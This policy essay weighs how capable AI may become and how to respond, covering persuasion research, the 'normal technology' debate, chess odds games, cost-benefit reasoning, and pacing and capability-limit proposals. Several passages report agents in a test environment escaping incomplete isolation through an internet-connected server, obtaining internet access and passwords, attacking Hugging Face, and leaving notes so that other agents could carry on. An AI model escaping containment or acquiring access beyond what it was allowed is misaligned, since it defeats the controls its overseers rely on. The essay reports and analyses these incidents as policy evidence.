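AI is now more persuasive than human experts, at least in typed conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with either an AI or a human persuader. The human persuaders included the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They could earn bonuses of up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the topics and researched them in advance.

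AI moved opinions by about 14 points more than a chat about a neutral subject did, while the debaters moved them by 8.3 points more. The team then gave 43 of the debaters a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved to 9.7 points, too small a gain to rule out chance. None of the 275 people tested in these two rounds was measurably more persuasive than AI.

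The advantage came mainly from speed. AI replied in less than a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made AI write short messages at a human pace, it did no better than the coached debaters. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people were very bad at telling which persuaders were making things up.

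AI could also persuade people to give a little more money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for a conversation with a professional fundraiser.

When the team contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and a single conversation no longer had a detectable effect on giving. Participants had also agreed to be in a study and chatted for about 14 minutes, which few people would do with a stranger who messaged them about politics. But one AI system can hold millions of conversations at once and return to the same people every week. The study did not test whether repeated conversations make the effect last, which matters more than how large the effect is after one chat.

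### The view that AI is a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the fullest case that rising capability need not bring catastrophe, in *AI as Normal Technology*. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they are not predicting that AI will be unimportant. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe today's AI, to predict what AI will be like in the foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it.

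One argument starts from the difference between intelligence and power, the ability to change the world. People today have much the same brains as people 10,000 years ago, but they are vastly more powerful because they have better tools and institutions. A clever system without tools, money or authority has little power, and people decide whether to give it any. People can also use AI as a tool to increase their own power.

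They then argue that these decisions take time. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, explains the three stages they distinguish. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a tool for legal research is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Most of AI's recent progress has been in invention. Diffusion is slow because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because they first had to rearrange buildings designed around a single steam engine. Organisations and regulators are even more cautious where mistakes can kill, as in medicine.

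Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control in the meantime with ordinary engineering methods that do not require an AI system to have good goals. Operators can give the system only the permissions it needs, check its work, and install switches that stop it automatically when something goes wrong.

They would put most of the effort against misuse into defences at the point of attack. A request for a friendly email doesn't show whether it comes from a salesman or a fraudster, but the recipient's email provider can look for suspicious links and senders. Such defences work whichever model the attacker uses. Restricting powerful models to a few trusted parties fails as soon as one model leaks, and it concentrates power.

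The essay's broadest prediction is that AI will transform the economy over decades rather than years, and that more and more human work will consist of directing and supervising AI. Narayanan's presentation *AI as Normal Technology* adds that AI will become involved in most knowledge work. The essay also predicts, more narrowly, that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

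Narayanan and Kapoor have maintained their view. They published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) five months after the essay and planned to develop the argument into a book. Kapoor still held the view in November 2026, when METR reported that models did poorly on open-ended research tasks.

The most detailed reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the *AI 2027* scenario. It disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that control is enough if a system's goals are bad. A later essay, *AI is not normal technology* (2026), argues that a gradual impact would not make AI the same kind of thing as earlier technologies.

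Slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. If hospitals take 20 years to let AI make diagnoses, AI cannot cause many wrong diagnoses in the meantime. But a criminal does not need a hospital's approval to use AI to attack its computers, and the hospital's caution may make matters worse by delaying its defences. If attackers can exploit a new flaw within a day and the hospital takes a month to install the repair, it is exposed for 29 days.

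The Hugging Face incident gives some support to both sides of this dispute. It happened inside a developer's own test environment, before the research model had any customers, so slow adoption offered no protection. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents, which is the kind of control that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but the isolation was incomplete. The agents got out through a server that had an internet connection for downloading software. One reader of Cotra's post asked why OpenAI had not run the tests on machines with no connection, which is an old and inexpensive precaution. The incident is therefore stronger evidence against the assumption that developers will apply ordinary controls well than against the controls themselves.

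Their prediction about persuasion has held so far, but mostly because it is narrow. People lose nothing by changing an opinion, and giving part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity is hardly acting against one's interests. Nobody has tested AI against expert persuaders where the listener has a lot to lose. Ordinary fraud shows that such persuasion is possible. Premise 8 of the case for calm, that capability is not power, is weakest where a system can persuade people to use their power on its behalf.

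### How far skill makes up for weaker resources

Chess offers a way to test whether power comes mainly from resources. If it does, a clever player who starts with fewer pieces should lose. Leela Chess Zero, a free program built on AlphaZero's method, has special versions that play with a piece missing from the start. By the usual values, a side's pieces apart from the king are worth 39 points, including 5 for each rook and 9 for the queen. Starting without a rook is therefore a loss of 13% of those points, or 23% for the queen.

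In November 2025, 17 strong players in Jerusalem played serious games against a version of Leela Chess Zero that started without a rook. The project's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives the results and compares them with fast games against grandmasters from the world's top 50. The performance rating in the last column is the Elo rating that the program's score implies.

| Time for each player | Average rating of opponents | Program's wins, draws and losses | Program's performance rating |
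|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 2,166 | 18, 8, 5 | 2,321 |
| Usually 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 2,714 | 39, 11, 9 | 2,909 |

A lead of a rook was not enough for most of these players. The program kept the position complicated, and each small human mistake gave back some of the lead. In the slow games, everyone who beat it scored at least 97% on a computer's measure of accuracy, and some players lost with 90% or more. Without its queen, the program performed at a rating somewhere between 2,000 and 2,700, depending on the speed of play, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024). The upper figure is grandmaster level.

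Resources still matter a lot. The operator of these special versions estimates that in slow chess, a player rated about 2,400, an international master, would score evenly against the program when it plays without a rook. No person would have a realistic chance against it with all its pieces. The program also performed almost 600 rating points lower in the slow games than in the fast ones, even though it moved quickly in both. People with time to think made up much of their disadvantage, just as the coached debaters matched AI when it had to write at their speed.

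In *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an amateur describes beating the chess program, after repeated attempts, when it started without its bishops and knights. The amateur kept exchanging pieces until the program had few possible moves left, then checked that none of them was dangerous. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to give AI systems few permissions, since superior skill helps a system little when it has only a few actions to choose from.

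These results come from the person who runs the program, and many of the players in Jerusalem were teenagers who may have been stronger than their ratings. The chess analogy has larger weaknesses. In chess, both sides see the whole board and the rules never change. The program has practised on a vast number of games, but nobody can practise taking over a company a million times. People facing a dangerous AI system could ask for help, change the rules or switch it off, none of which a chess player can do. The program can also play again after a loss, while an AI system caught trying to seize control might never get a second attempt.

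Other differences favour the machine. A chess program cannot take extra pieces from outside the board or make a thousand copies of itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face started without internet access or passwords and obtained both, so an AI that starts in a weak position may not stay in one. The chess results make it unsafe to assume that a system with few resources must lose to people who have more, but they don't show how large a disadvantage AI could overcome outside a game.

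### Dangerous in one field and weak in others

The same attack shows how uneven an AI system's abilities can be. The agents had read the published version of the test, in which the scorer checks how a model found its answer, but OpenAI's version didn't include that check. The agents already had the correct answers and could have submitted them days earlier for the same score, so their highly skilled break-in gained them nothing. A system with better judgement might have done less damage, so a weakness such as poor judgement can make a skilled system more dangerous.

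Whether a weakness in an AI system protects people depends on how many skills the harm requires. Suppose an attack needs five different skills, and a system succeeds 95% of the time on four of them but only 5% of the time on the fifth. Its chance of completing the attack is 0.95⁴ × 0.05, or about 4%. If a malicious person does the fifth part and succeeds 90% of the time, the chance rises to about 73%. The weakness protects people from the system acting alone, but not from the system and that person working together. In the biology trial, the missing skill was partly manual. A beginner could not supply it, but a trained biologist might.

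An average score hides all of this. GPT-5's 57% on the AGI tests of Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, included a zero for storing new long-term memories. A model with that limitation may still be able to sustain a plan lasting several days. The agents in July got around the same kind of limitation by leaving notes, at first often just for themselves. Other agents found the notes and added to them, and the work continued after the agents that had started it were gone.

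## How to act when the ceiling is unknown

Developers and governments have to decide how to treat AI before anyone knows how capable it can become. In January 2017, researchers and business leaders met at Asilomar in California and drew up the 23 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles*, which hundreds of people signed. Principle 19, on "capability caution", states that because there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Principle 20 adds that advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth, so people should plan for it accordingly.

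Taken literally, the Capability Caution Principle is only advice not to claim more than we know. It counts equally against confident claims that AI will stop improving near the human level and that it will never stop. Conn read it more strongly, arguing that until there is concrete evidence, it is "safer to assume that there are no upper limits" and to plan accordingly.

The stronger reading does not follow from the literal one. An engineer in a town with no flood records shouldn't assume the river never rises above two metres, but she can't build a wall against a flood of unlimited height either. She has to choose a height based on how likely floods of each size are, what they would destroy and what each metre of wall costs.

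The researchers Conn interviewed supported the principle for different reasons. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville wanted AI safety to follow cryptography, where people prepare for the worst case by default. If AI turned out less capable than feared, he said, "we will still be in great shape". Stefano Ermon of Stanford also preferred caution, because people a hundred years ago could hardly have imagined today's world. Dan Weld agreed that scientists should avoid unjustified assumptions, but the principle bothered him. He thought people would take it as a hint that superhuman AI was imminent and be distracted from nearer problems such as job losses.

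Guruduth Banavar, then a vice president at IBM, opposed assuming a ceiling because he did not want "artificial limits on how advanced AI can be". His colleague Francesca Rossi saw no upper limit to what people and AI could achieve together. Yampolskiy endorsed the same principle as Banavar, but he wanted to prepare for dangerous AI while Banavar wanted to avoid holding back useful AI, so the principle alone is not enough to decide what to do.

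Yampolskiy compares AI with cryptography, where planning for the worst case is sensible because it takes little extra computation. In AES, a standard method of encryption, moving from a 128-bit to a 256-bit key adds about 40% to the user's computation and multiplies the number of keys an attacker must try by 2¹²⁸. But planning for the worst case with AI could mean giving up years of medical research.

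### When preparing pays

Preparing for a high ceiling is worth the cost, on average, if

p × e × L > c

- p is the probability that the ceiling is high enough for AI to do the harm in question.
- L is the loss to expect in that case if nobody prepares.
- e is the share of the loss that preparing would avert.
- c is the cost of preparing, which people pay wherever the ceiling is.

Suppose the loss L is $1,000 billion, preparing costs c = $10 billion, and preparing averts a fifth of the loss, so e is 0.2. Preparing then saves $200 billion if the ceiling is high and nothing if it is low. The break-even probability is 10 / 200, or 5%. Someone who is 90% sure that AI will plateau at a harmless level should still prepare, because a 10% chance of saving $200 billion is worth $20 billion, which is more than the $10 billion cost.

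The inequality shows whether one measure is better than doing nothing. To choose between measures, we compare their net gains, p × e × L − c. The next table does this with invented figures, keeping L at 1,000.

| Measure | Share of loss averted | Cost | Break-even p | Net gain if p = 10% | Net gain if p = 50% | Net gain if p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and monitoring | 20% | 10 | 5% | 10 | 90 | 170 |
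| Slowing down | 50% | 150 | 30% | −100 | 100 | 300 |
| Stopping | 90% | 500 | 56% | −410 | −50 | 310 |

Three people who agree on every cost and benefit could favour three different policies, simply because they disagree about p.

Nobody can calculate p, but disagreement about it matters only when people's estimates fall on both sides of a break-even point. People whose estimates range from 10% to 60% can all support testing, but they would have to narrow their disagreement before they could agree to slow down.

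Disagreements about e matter just as much. If testing averted 2% of the loss instead of 20%, its break-even probability would rise from 5% to 50%. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing AI made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have taught us little about making later systems safe. Current models do show the relevant faults, so he thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could now greatly reduce the risk. In the formula's terms, he believes e was close to zero in 2023 and is large today.

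The rule breaks down when the possible loss is enormous. If we represent human extinction by raising L from 1,000 to a billion, the break-even probability for testing falls to one in 20 million. Almost any measure then passes, including measures that contradict each other. For example, stopping AI might prevent it from causing extinction, but speeding it up might prevent extinction from an engineered virus. Philosophers call this kind of problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed stranger gets someone's wallet by promising a fantastically large reward.

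One defence is to count a huge loss only when some evidence supports both its probability and how it would happen. AI probably passes that test. Ege Erdil, one of the more sceptical forecasters, still puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%. An explosion might not end in disaster, but the case for preparing for it doesn't depend on a one-in-20-million chance.

Yampolskiy's rule also leaves out the cost of precautions. His remark that people would "still be in great shape" if they were wrong treats c as zero. For some precautions, c is close to zero. Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, and those repairs are useful wherever the ceiling is. But c would be far above zero for a long halt. A precaution can even have a negative e, because if only careful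 developers slow down, careless ones may build the most capable systems first.

### Pauses and pacing

Proposals to limit the pace of AI predate the events of 2026. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause. Two months later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to limit how much frontier capability grows each year. It also proposed an international inspector, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, for any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. Constantin mentions another call, made in July 2026 by 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other companies.

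"Pacing the frontier" became the usual name for such ideas in September, with Amodei's essay. He gave two reasons for his change of mind. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The break-in at Hugging Face also convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage. He feared that, in as little as half a year to a year, agents like these might build a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers, that spanned the whole internet. He proposed three steps:

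1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves.
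3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI followed. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observed that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed the plan in his reply.

Some developers also held back their own work. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, Greg Brockman said that OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive. OpenAI also halted the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. But developers kept releasing stronger models, as the Washington Post noted in a report cited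 in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

On 30 November, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by then. Mathur reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has built restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models from theft.

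If time horizons double every four months, a six-week delay is about a third of a doubling. Amodei calls the delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had gone public eleven days before announcing the delay, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A share price can move for many reasons in one day, but the rise gives no sign that investors object to a short delay.

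The same day, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing. Under this law, regulators could block training as well as commercial releases. Amodei still considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely.

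The speed limit is the most precise of these ideas. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* describes it as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much more capable model to build its successor. This would limit a developer to four to six generations a year, which rules out the ever-shorter generations that Toby Ord's runaway to infinity requires. Capability could still grow very fast. If it doubled with each generation, it would rise between 16-fold and 64-fold in a year. A developer might also avoid the wait by improving its models in many steps, each too small to count as "much more capable".

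The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposal but doubts that it is strong enough, because a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little. He says that Anthropic already has one safety framework for a Californian law and another for its own use. He also reports that outside evaluators have not received the same access as employees, since developers have trade secrets to protect. He asks Amodei, who gives reasons for rejecting a pause, to say more clearly whether a pause would be desirable if every country joined it.

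### OpenAI's proposals for limits on capability

Pacing limits how fast AI improves, whereas OpenAI's proposals would limit how capable it may become. In OpenAI's 22 November essay, Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, perhaps with a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. He wanted to base the limits on log-perplexity and other measurements. Altman called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile".

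Altman and Brockman widened the proposal on 30 November with two principles. First, there should be limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, which can rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Second, developers should show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The two wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control by building it. Altman called this "a high-level idea" in the post that NDTV Profit reproduces, and said that the details would matter a lot.

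Important details are missing. Neither post names a value for the first limit. Pachocki expects new abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but he does not propose stopping there. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that he also did not specify the monitoring milestone or how to measure it.

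It is also unclear what a limit relative to people would mean. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text and involves no human score. Human abilities depend on tools, too. If the limit is set relative to people who use the latest AI, each better model makes people more capable and so raises the limit for the next one. If it is set relative to people working unaided, it hardly rises. The proposal could permit very different systems depending on that choice.

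No one has the job of checking that developers comply. Diario TI points out that OpenAI calculates its scores on its own private code, so outsiders cannot reproduce them. Participants in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce. They warned that companies might underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold.

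The agreement also has no penalty for breaking it. Suppose a developer gains $50 billion by crossing a limit first and keeps the money even if caught. If the chance of getting caught is 20%, the fine must exceed $250 billion to make crossing unprofitable on average. If inspectors raise that chance to 90%, a fine of $56 billion is enough. Better verification therefore allows a smaller penalty, but an agreement without verification or penalties depends on developers' goodwill.

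A limit based on log-perplexity alone would also not account for the gains from longer reasoning, so a developer could stay just above the agreed value and keep improving its systems. The "other measurements" that Pachocki wants to include would have to cover those gains.

Early reactions focused on who would decide. Amodei welcomed the publication of OpenAI's scores as a step towards a common measure. Neither OpenAI nor Amodei proposes to stop development. Diario TI's comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic found that they differ mainly on where authority should come from. OpenAI wants an agreement between developers and gives governments no specific role, while Amodei wants a law and argues that self-regulation is not enough.

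*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes firmer limits, with legal caps on the computing power that anyone may use to train or run an AI system. Developers know how much computing power a training run will use before they start it. Because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, Aguirre thinks inspectors could verify compliance through those companies, and some of the controls could be built into the chips. He would still allow powerful tools that do not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence.

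Better algorithms weaken a cap on training compute over time. If they make training three times as efficient each year, regulators would have to cut the permitted compute by two-thirds every year to hold capability steady.

### The case against limits

The most practical objection is that if one country limits its developers, another country's developers may pass them. Amodei puts the American lead over China at 6 to 12 months, so a six-week delay would use up between about an eighth and a quarter of it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected the call for a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called pacing an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

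OpenAI makes the same argument about companies. Altman and Brockman want shared standards so that progress can continue without putting the more cautious "at a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. That supports common limits over voluntary ones, but it doesn't help if a rival refuses to join. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the United States has other ways to manage the risk from China. Amodei wants to keep restrictions on chip exports, which would reduce the downside of a delay by slowing China too.

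Limits also delay benefits. Amodei's father died a few years before researchers found a cure for his disease, and Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If AI would provide a treatment that saves 500,000 lives a year, delaying that treatment by a year would lead to 500,000 more deaths. This loss is serious even at a modest probability, and it belongs in c. But it counts only if limits hold up the treatment. Much medical research waits for trials in people, which would take just as long with a more capable model, and developers could keep using existing models during a pause.

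Limits on AI also give power to those who set them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares, with claims of a $30 trillion market. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had been harsher in October 2025, accusing Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that a company shapes the rules in its own favour. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Anthropic's leaders were sincere.

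A sincere company head can still propose rules that help his company, and which companies gain depends on the kind of rule. A fixed ceiling on capability hurts the leading company most, because its rivals can catch up while it waits. Expensive audits and licences hurt small companies most, because they have less revenue to pay for them. OpenAI tried to avoid this in its 2023 proposal by exempting models below a high threshold from licences and audits.

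Karpf's objection is an argument for public rules rather than for no rules. But a public agency that can block a training run also has a say in who gets the most capable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful models to a few trusted parties partly because that would concentrate power. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* also opposes, at least in principle, concentrating power among "a few companies, governments, or individuals". Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but they do not propose how it should decide.
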